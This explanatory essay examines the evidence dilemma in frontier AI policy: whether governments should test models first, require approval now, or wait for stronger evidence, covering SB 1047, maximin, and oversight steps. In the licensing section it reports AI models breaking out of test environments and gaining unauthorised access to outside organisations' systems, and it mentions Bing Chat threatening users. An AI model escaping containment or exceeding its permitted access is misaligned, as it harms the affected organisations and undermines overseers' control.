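# The evidence dilemma in AI policy: whether to test first and regulate later

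## The evidence dilemma and the steps of AI oversight

The evidence dilemma is the choice governments face between acting on the risks of artificial intelligence before anyone understands them well and waiting for evidence that may come too late to prevent much of the harm. Rules written early may miss their target or do damage of their own. The dilemma mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. One proposed way out is for governments to test the models first and decide later what, if anything, to forbid.

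The term "evidence dilemma" comes from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Governments commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and more than a hundred to the second, published in February 2026. About thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content, and neither edition recommends specific policies.

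### Two statements of the dilemma

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) attributed the evidence dilemma to the "pace and unpredictability" of progress in AI. Early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting might leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, for instance if capabilities and their risks increased suddenly. Bengio gave the example of cheating on schoolwork with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk appears, the less a government can manage it by reacting, and the more useful preparation becomes. Even between the end of writing on 5 December 2024 and the report's publication the next month, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that included a breakthrough, which Bengio had until recently thought out of reach, on a test of abstract reasoning.

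In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the dilemma but changed its definition, which no longer mentions sudden leaps. The difficulty is now that capabilities rise quickly while evidence about risk is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". They also see a greater risk in acting early than the 2025 edition did, because they warn that a rule could be harmful rather than just unnecessary, and could end up "entrenching ineffective interventions". An example from elsewhere in the same edition shows how a rule can become outdated. Some current laws and policies impose risk-management duties only on developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve performance by letting a trained model compute for longer when it answers, so a model can become more capable without exceeding that amount.

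The change of wording matters because the two versions point towards different precautions. A government worried about sudden leaps wants powers ready before it needs them, while one worried about slow evidence and rules that are hard to change wants faster evidence and rules it can revise. People who favour licensing and people who favour restraint can both find support in the report, perhaps because it had to be acceptable to so many governments. Both editions also frame the choice rather starkly, as one between acting on thin evidence and waiting for "conclusive" data. Governments mostly legislate somewhere between the two, and how much evidence is enough depends on what they intend to do with it.

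### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, a society can still change its course but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but the car had become entrenched because other technologies had grown up around it, and changing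 one meant changing many.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, because people decide about new technologies under ignorance, which he considered worse than risk. A gambler faces risk, since he knows the possible outcomes and can attach odds to them. A government in 1908 could not have listed the possible outcomes, so it had no expected gain to maximise. His remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if a mistake can be detected quickly and cheaply, does little damage while it lasts, and can be undone quickly at low cost. He treated this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open, and he conceded that such flexibility is usually expensive.

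Collingridge also described the signs of an inflexible technology, which Genus and Stirling list as long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI shows at least the last two. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers have announced data-centre investments in the hundreds of billions. Whether a particular release can be reversed depends on how the company makes the model available. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it if an unexpected problem appears, but one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. By Collingridge's test, publishing the weights calls for more care beforehand, even when the two models are identical and the benefits of openness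 are large.

Croy thought that Collingridge's remedy, corrigibility, assumed the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Corrigibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how frequent and how serious the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Croy still concluded that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so some prediction is possible, and developers should keep at least some corrigible options among those they pursue. His objection still applies to AI policy. A government can reverse a decision to hold off on binding rules whenever it likes, but it cannot necessarily reverse what happens in the meantime. Judging whether a cautious first step is easy to correct therefore requires estimating how fast harm could arrive.

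With cars, ignorance came first and entrenchment followed, but with general-purpose AI the two overlap. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems, and these people already depend on the technology to some degree. Meanwhile, the best systems improve markedly from month to month, and major legislation takes years. A government therefore has to deal with an entrenched model and its poorly understood successor at the same time.

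Rules can also become entrenched. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies that society could no longer change, and the 2026 edition extends that worry to the rules meant to control them. But Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, that early choices by engineers and policymakers can set the path for later ones, and that this is a reason to assess risks and build in safeguards early. Entrenchment therefore does not by itself favour delay, since doing nothing is also an early choice that companies will build around.

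The last complication is that AI developers already have some of the missing knowledge. They know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Manufacturers in 1908 had no such private knowledge of what would happen to urban air. Bengio and colleagues trace the evidence dilemma both to these information asymmetries and to gaps in the science. Access to models and records can greatly reduce the asymmetries. It can do less about the gaps in the science, although more people running more tests should help to narrow them.

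### Three things "evidence" can mean

Calls for "more evidence" conflate at least three claims that need separate support: that a model has a dangerous capability; that the capability causes harm in the world, given everything else an attacker or careless user would need; and that a particular rule would reduce the harm without imposing too great a burden. Laboratory tests can provide evidence about capability, but showing harm usually requires field data. A rule's effect is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule.

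A minister deciding in early 2026 whether to regulate AI models because of biological weapons would have had a fair amount of evidence about what the models could do, but very little about actual harm or whether rules worked. Bengio reported experiments in which a general-purpose AI system, asked to plan the production of such weapons, sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. One developer responded by raising its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, which is weaker evidence than finding that they would. There is much less evidence about harm. Real attempts still require materials, skill and money, and Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult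 to assess how far the material barriers still hold people back. Much of the relevant research is also classified. Evidence that current risk-management practices work in real use "remains limited", for this risk and for others.

Non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI, by contrast, is a documented harm with identifiable victims, and no laboratory test is needed to establish that AI systems can produce it. But there is no reliable data on how common it is, and no effective remedy. Bengio found that no combination of technical measures could fully resolve the problem. In cybersecurity, one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities, planted or already present, in the real software used in a competition. Criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks by the end of 2025, but as of the 2026 edition it was still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

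How severe the dilemma seems also depends on what counts as evidence of harm. Bommasani and colleagues would count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of comparable technologies as well as observed injuries, because they consider the science of AI too young to supply the randomised trials on which medicine relies. A government that accepts this broader range of evidence can act sooner, but it also runs a greater risk of error, because a simulation depends on the assumptions of the people who built it. They also recommend "evidence-generating policy", which includes duties to disclose, independent assessment and a system for reporting harmful incidents, to give later lawmakers firmer evidence.

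### The steps of oversight

Governments can oversee frontier models with weaker or stronger measures, and they need more evidence for the stronger ones.

Disclosure is the lightest step of oversight. The developer must publish or report information such as its safety plan, test results and serious incidents. The government then learns part of what the company already knows, and can enforce the duty to report, warn the public and decide what to do next. This is mostly process regulation, meaning rules on how developers work and what they document, rather than substantive limits on what they may do with their systems.

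Testing access goes further by letting officials or their contractors examine the model themselves. When this happens before release, it is called pre-deployment access. Testers learn firsthand about the model's capabilities and the weaknesses in its safeguards, but such tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, a problem known as the evaluation gap. If a result is worrying, officials can only tell the developer and try to persuade it to act.

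If the law adds a power to require changes, the government can order a particular safeguard and test again to learn whether it works, though the company still decides when to release. A stop power lets the government delay or block the model's release, which gives it time to learn more. Licensing, the strongest form, bars anyone from releasing a frontier model, or under some designs even developing one, without prior approval. The government can therefore ask for whatever evidence it considers necessary and refuse approval if it is not satisfied.

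The step from disclosure to testing adds the most knowledge. Later steps mainly add authority, though licensing also shifts the burden of proof. Under a stop power, as legislators would ordinarily draft it, officials must point to a danger before they can intervene, whereas licensing requires the developer to make the case for safety. Bengio noted the same division among the early-warning systems and risk frameworks that might ease the dilemma. Some trigger set measures when evidence of risk appears, while others require evidence of safety before release. The two approaches might lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong either way, but they lead to different decisions when it is weak. For example, the developers of some 2025 models could not rule out that the models would help people trying to make biological weapons. A regulator that had to show danger might have been unable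 to act on that result, while one that needed proof of safety might have been unable to approve the release. The developers resolved the question themselves by adding safeguards.

Two government bodies matter most for testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, tests frontier models but has no power to block them. Its staff also share the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, so some of the report's support staff come from an organisation with a stake in the value of testing, even if the writers control the text. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Both bodies are therefore at the second step, testing access. Moving to a stronger step is an escalation, and a developer or a government can promise one in advance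 through an if-then commitment, under which a stated measure follows if a test finds a stated capability. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several of those frameworks include such commitments.

### Four answers

People who accept that the dilemma is real disagree about which step to take now. Some would hold back new binding rules until stronger evidence shows that a harm exists and that a particular rule would reduce it. Others would require approval now, because they think the developer of a potentially dangerous model should have to show that it is safe enough to release. A third group would begin with disclosure and access for testing, and add binding powers later if the findings warrant them. A fourth would combine testing access with a narrow power, available from the start, to stop a release when testers find a sufficiently grave danger.

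## The case for waiting for stronger evidence

The case for delaying binding rules rests on the burden they can impose. A duty to publish test results is easy to obey and easy to withdraw, so a government can justify it on modest evidence. A rule that blocks a release, or makes a developer liable for what strangers do with its model, can be far more burdensome, and if it is mistaken, everyone who would have benefited from the model loses out. In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign an AI safety bill, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, a group of seventeen researchers, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They thought that major legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers passed it without clearly understanding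 the risks.

They defined neither phrase, so it is unclear how much evidence would be enough. But they wanted governments to act in the meantime. They favoured transparency requirements for advanced models, suggested a registry of capable ones, and called for an early-warning system combining laboratory tests with reports of actual misuse. They also proposed a blueprint pairing possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People who disagreed about which findings were likely could then still agree on how to respond to them. Rishi Bommasani, the first author, was also first author of the 2025 California report, which accepted simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence, so a high standard need not mean waiting until people have been harmed.

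### The marginal-risk test

Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the risks of existing computer systems. He cited the early internet as a technology that justified such a change. It brought worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, and it left the countries that relied most on computers more vulnerable than others, so governments had to change their approach to security. Casado thought AI had done nothing comparable. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. Many had also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential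 election, but he had seen no meaningful example of this.

Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a toxin. To test whether it adds risk, researchers could ask one group of volunteers to plan the work with a search engine and another to do so with a search engine and the chatbot. If both groups do equally well, the chatbot adds nothing and needs no special rule. Bengio reported bioweapons-planning experiments that made roughly this comparison and found a difference, though only in the quality of the plans.

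Bommasani and colleagues also recommended studying marginal risk, but they meant any additional risk compared with tools such as search engines. Casado meant "a new class of risk" that existing policy cannot handle, which is a much harder test to pass. A model that made ordinary fraud ten times as common would add a lot of risk in the first sense and perhaps none in the second. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the California bill, used the first sense when he told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms. He wanted to know whether large models would make it easier for them to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

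Casado wrote in December 2024 that discussion of marginal risk still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals. That is no longer true of cybersecurity, where attackers already use general-purpose AI. He could still reply that existing law forbids hacking. His firm, a16z, later called in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* for proper funding to enforce existing law and for new laws only where that law falls short. Casado wanted thorough research on marginal risk, but his essay proposed no disclosure requirement, and without disclosure outside researchers would struggle to do that research.

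### Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophe

No such comparison is possible for human extinction, so advocates of strict rules have often relied on probability estimates instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue that governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their site AI as Normal Technology, they consider the ways a forecaster might justify a number. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and the judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying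 to persuade one another, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. The middle half of the specialist forecasters put it at between about zero and 1%.

A forecaster's track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every very rare risk, some of them enormously. By their calculation, telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. The difference matters because even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives seems to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom, for example by cutting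 off companies' and users' access to open models, on the basis of a number that nobody can explain to them.

This is a good argument against any policy that depends on a particular probability of extinction. It is weaker against a law aimed at cyberattacks or chemical weapons, for which there is at least some evidence about capability. It also does not show that the risk of extinction is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader replied beneath the essay that the uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a defensible view of how a liberal state should behave, but it does not follow from the weakness of the forecasts.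 They still favour government policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Narayanan also signed the article by Bommasani and colleagues, which supports transparency and research.

### The veto of SB 1047 and how early rules go wrong

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took at least 10^26 computing operations to train. It would also have covered models derived from these if another company had spent $10 million or more on the changes, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable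 if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of how it determined which models to regulate. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's standards also did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for the most basic functions. Newsom wanted to base regulation on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a phrase he did not explain. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he said he had signed more than a dozen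 bills on specific, known risks in the previous thirty days. He offered no evidence for his own forecast that small models might become as dangerous as large ones.

The veto message illustrates the first way an early rule can do harm, which is by using the wrong proxy for danger. Legislators cannot simply write "dangerous models" into a statute, so they choose something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. Bommasani and colleagues found "no solid evidence" behind the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the US executive order then in force. If the proxy is poor, the rule burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones. Companies also have a reason to design around the threshold, which further weakens the link between the proxy and the danger.

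Regulation can also burden the wrong firms. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, auditors and paperwork whether it has fifty employees or fifty thousand. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy, discusses the danger that regulation will entrench large companies against startups. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, and Casado admitted to a conference audience that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased and should not have been "driving the conversation" about SB 1047, Fortune (2024) reported. The argument about fixed costs is still sound, but it applies poorly to SB 1047, because few startups could spend $100 million on a model. The objection about small firms also conflicts with Newsom's objection about small models. If lawmakers rely on size alone, a threshold high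 enough to spare startups will miss any dangerous model that a startup can afford to build.

Finally, early rules can be hard to repeal. Companies that have paid to comply have little reason to want new competitors excused, and officials rarely ask for their own programme to be abolished. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe, as evidence that premature rules can backfire. The example supports less than they suggest, because the United States abolished controls on fares and routes but kept the safety rules, which are the closer parallel to rules on dangerous models. AI rules can also be revised after they pass, as the EU did when it postponed some of the duties in its AI Act. Rules are easiest to reverse before companies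 have organised themselves around them, which is a reason to include review dates from the start.

### DeepMind's rule for deferring risks

Shah and colleagues defend a narrower kind of waiting. For most risks they recommend that developers "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a system in stages, watching for harm and tightening safeguards where harm appears. They reject this for risks that could significantly harm humanity, because the first case could already be a disaster. For these they ask whether the capability behind the risk could arise from improvements that are already foreseeable. If it could, they say researchers should work on safeguards without waiting for proof. If it could not, they defer the risk until there is more evidence about the capability, and speed up safety research in the meantime. The later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded. If the worry was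 justified, safeguards will be much easier to design once researchers know how the capability works.

Under this rule, Shah and colleagues defer far less than Casado would. They plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They treat misuse for cyberattacks as a present concern. They put off the novel risks of superintelligence, of systems that edit their own weights, and of "goal drift", in which a model's aims change as it learns new concepts during use.

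All of this depends on being able to foresee the deferred capabilities. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. This allows for some surprises, provided they are not too large, frequent or general. In support, they note that big jumps are rare in the history of technology, and that models almost never go from chance to above 90% on a task in a single step of scaling. They also cite research that predicted overall benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. This evidence is reasonable but limited, because an error of 20 points could easily hide the difference between a model that fails at a dangerous task and one that often succeeds.

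The larger difficulty is that Shah and colleagues assume continuity only with respect to these inputs, and explicitly not with respect to calendar time. If AI systems begin to do much of AI research, several years of progress could happen in months. The researchers would respond by using AI to speed up safety research too, which might work for a laboratory that can reassign its staff in a week but would not help a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. Their rule is sensible for a developer setting research priorities, and the paper leaves out wider questions of governance, but a government that adopted the rule would need much longer warning.

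Goal drift, one of the risks Shah and colleagues deferred, shows how short the warning can be. They set it aside partly because models seemed poor at learning new skills from a few examples, and they cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of that ability. But OpenAI's o3, the model whose results surprised Bengio, had already done unexpectedly well on those puzzles four months before the paper appeared, and later models have done better still. These results remove one of the researchers' reasons for thinking goal drift was remote. They had other reasons, though, and puzzles are a narrow measure of learning, so the scores do not show that the danger has arrived.

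### Whether the existing evidence is skewed

Waiting for evidence is also less neutral than it appears if the evidence is biased. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the evidence is biased and that a government relying on it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies disclose information selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers could not learn from the episode. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. Openly prejudiced statements are fairly easy to detect and remove from a language model, but subtler associations remain, and few laboratory tests can predict a model's effects on a whole society. Risks without precedent produce no data until they occur. The space shuttle Challenger had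 flown successfully nine times before it exploded, and those flights made it easier to dismiss the engineers' warnings.

Casper and colleagues worry most about industry money, since companies that would be subject to regulation do much of the research on AI and fund a good deal of the rest. An article calling for a high evidentiary standard did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. A note added in October 2024 said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The omission was a serious lapse, but it does not make the argument wrong. The article also called for transparency requirements that would have applied to companies like theirs.

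Casper and colleagues draw a historical parallel with tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and they set his words beside a very similar passage from the letter in which members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047. S. J. Green, who had helped to organise British American Tobacco's campaign for delay as its head of research, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". The parallel shows that an industry can use calls for more research as a tactic. It is weaker as a guide to the evidence on AI, because by 1965 the tobacco companies were disputing the US Surgeon General's finding that smoking causes lung cancer, and there is no such finding yet for the gravest AI risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason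 to postpone substantive limits, and they want duties to document and disclose first.

People can also abuse thin evidence to argue for regulation. An established company may support an alarming account of AI because the resulting rules would keep competitors out, a form of regulatory capture that Casado fears. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction run too high because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and then spend their time with others who agree. Calls for caution do not settle whether to regulate now or wait. Sunstein (2003), a legal scholar, argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk, and that it seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Delaying the release of a useful medical system can cause deaths, and so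 can a reckless release. Each side can accuse the other of bad faith, but the accusations do not show whether acting too soon or waiting too long is the more common mistake.

### How often precaution is a false alarm

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a risk that was minor or did not exist. They found 88 and compared each with the current science. Only four turned out to be false alarms: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

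*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, explains that a case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science gave high confidence, at least 67%, that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the risk was real in about a third of the cases, including acid rain, and that the science remained unsettled in another third. The rest included scares on which no government had acted, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

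Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputed their classification, complaining that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. That could explain why they found so few false alarms. Even if every label is right, four out of 88 is not an error rate for precautionary rules, because the sample consisted of cases that critics had chosen to complain about, rather than a random selection of all such rules.

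For AI, the study's definition of a false alarm matters more than the number it found. The definition excludes rules that address a real risk but cover the wrong products or cost far more than they save, and those were the main complaints about SB 1047. The study therefore casts doubt on the claim that regulators usually act against dangers that don't exist, but it provides little evidence about how often they choose a bad remedy for a real one. AI also changes faster than the hazards in the sample. Saccharin is the same substance it was in 1977, so scientists had decades to determine whether it was harmful, while a frontier model may be obsolete before anyone finishes studying it.

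The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can arise even when the authorities have precedents to guide them. In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of 1918, and as far as officials knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccine to immunise the whole population, and about 40 million people received it. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign caused some deaths. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea. By some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few members considered it during a break and rejected it because too many people might die before the vaccine reached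 them.

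## The case for requiring approval now

People who want governments to license frontier models argue that wrongly refusing a harmless model is a smaller mistake than approving a dangerous one. A regulator can approve the harmless model a few months later, but may have no way to undo the harm a dangerous one causes. If the accounts are right, officials reasoned in much the same way in 1976, when they chose to vaccinate people against a possible epidemic instead of stockpiling the vaccine. They accepted the risk of wasting money and injuring some people because waiting could have left millions unprotected when the virus arrived. The epidemic never came, so the vaccinations wasted money and injured some people.

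### Harms that nobody can undo

The case for requiring approval now is clearest for models with open weights, because nobody can recall the copies and a later ban binds only the people who choose to obey it. The developer's safeguards offer little protection, because users can train them out of the model. This can cost as little as $200, according to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay by the researcher David Janků for the Centre for Future Generations. Even a company that keeps its model on its own servers can only cut off a customer who has used it to design a pathogen, not recall the pathogen.

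Janků thinks approval at release would come too late. A laboratory might train a dangerous model by accident, or build one deliberately to study it, and by the time its tests reveal the danger, someone could already steal or leak the weights. Meta's LLaMA model leaked, although it was not dangerous. The events of summer 2026 showed that models can also do harm during testing, whether or not they are publicly released. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from the test environments of outside evaluators and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

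Janků therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build, and to demand safety guarantees before development begins. A regulator could not test a model that did not yet exist, but it could examine the developer's security, its plans for containing tests and the amount of computing power it meant to use, much as a nuclear regulator reviews a reactor's design before construction. Such a review could plausibly have caught weak containment of the kind behind the 2026 break-ins, but it would help much less with a capability that nobody expected the model to have.

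### Making developers produce the evidence

Licensing also changes who suffers when evidence is missing. Where officials bear the burden of proof, a developer that tells them little can release its model anyway. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft explained in a blog post that very long chats could confuse the model and that it could mirror a user's tone. Under a licensing law, the company might have had to support that explanation with test results before its next model was approved. A developer can usually produce this evidence more cheaply than the government can.

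Medicine is the usual precedent. Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to show that a new drug works before they sell it, and companies now pay for large trials that few others would fund. Governments also generally require approval where one failure could kill many people at once, as in civil aviation and nuclear power. Casar, a sponsor of a licensing bill in Congress, exaggerated when he said of voluntary commitments that this "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), since American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

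The developer knows the most about its model, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable result. Janků cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. A developer that has to prove its model safe will be tempted to choose easy tests. Drug regulators guard against this by reviewing trial plans in advance and checking the data afterwards, which takes a large expert staff. An AI regulator would need one too, so a government that required licences would still have to learn how to test models.

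### The maximin rule

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, made a more formal argument for precaution in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare. Tokson (2024) was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that governments should ignore estimates of the risk of extinction. He pointed out that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact odds. For catastrophic risks of this kind, he recommended maximin, a rule that picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

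The invented figures below show how the rule works. They measure the benefit to society, with negative numbers for harm.

| Policy | Models prove manageable | Models prove dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No approval needed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Approval required | 60 | −100 | −100 |

Requiring approval loses 40 points if the models are manageable, because it delays useful products and keeps some off the market. If the models are dangerous, it prevents most but not all of the harm, since regulators miss things. Its worst outcome is −100 rather than −1,000, so it is the maximin choice.

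Tokson thinks the rule fits AI because nobody can foresee the technology's path and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. He relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Experts gave lower figures in the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, where only about a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 above 12%.

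He also denies that such estimates are baseless. A forecaster can estimate separately how likely developers are to build AI more capable than people, how likely it is to have aims that conflict with ours, and how likely it would then be to wipe us out, and multiply the three. Each step has some precedent. Programs already beat people at chess and Go. One system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted all of it because that was the fastest method. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. This method is better than a bare guess, but multiplying compounds the errors. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the numbers therefore largely holds, although it does little to weaken the case for maximin, which needs no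 precise probabilities.

That indifference to probability is also the rule's main weakness. With the figures in the table, a government that weighted each outcome by its probability would require approval only if the chance of danger exceeded about 4.3%. A government following maximin would require it even if the chance were one in a million, and would almost certainly give up 40 points by doing so. Tokson avoids this absurdity by limiting the rule to "nontrivial" risks. Somebody then has to judge which risks are trivial, but that takes only a rough probability threshold, which is much easier to defend than an exact estimate. The experts' estimates in the tournament fell on both sides of 4.3%, so weighting the outcomes by probability would not have settled the matter for them either.

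John Rawls, the philosopher who did most to make maximin famous, thought it reasonable only for people who care little about what they might gain above a safe minimum. Few people feel that way about AI. Casar himself looks forward to the "medical breakthroughs" it could bring. Tokson departs from maximin when he concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it held back probably outweighed the harms, because maximin does not weigh the two against each other.

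Maximin also does not lead directly to licensing. The table has only two options, but a real government could also choose disclosure, testing or a power to stop particular releases. Tokson's own example of a good early law, California's SB 1047, would not have required advance approval. He called it a small step in the right direction. An advocate of licensing must also show that lighter rules would leave the worst outcome almost as bad. The arguments about irreversible harm and missing evidence are attempts to show this, and the case for licensing depends more on them than on maximin.

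### When both choices could end in catastrophe

Suppose an approval rule slows down careful developers in one country while a less careful developer elsewhere keeps going and builds the dangerous model first. The worst outcome under approval is then also −1,000, and maximin ranks the two policies equally. If someone scores the rival's catastrophe slightly worse, at −1,001, maximin favours releasing models without approval. A serious decision should not depend on so small a difference between two imagined disasters. Yet many people regard losing the race as the worst case. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported.

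Defenders of approval reply that governments have more chances to recover from falling behind a rival than from allowing a dangerous release. A country that is losing its lead can often see this happening and respond by speeding up its reviews, restricting the rival's supply of advanced chips or negotiating. It has no such remedy once a developer has released a dangerous model's weights. Racing also makes the leader less careful, as the Uber case suggests, so staying ahead may not prevent the catastrophe.

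This is a reasonable answer, but it no longer relies on maximin. It relies on judgments about how likely each catastrophe is and how easily a government could change course. Those judgments depend on how long approval takes. A review lasting a few weeks would do little harm to a country with a comfortable lead, but an open-ended halt could cause it to lose that lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory halt in the United States without an international agreement.

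### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

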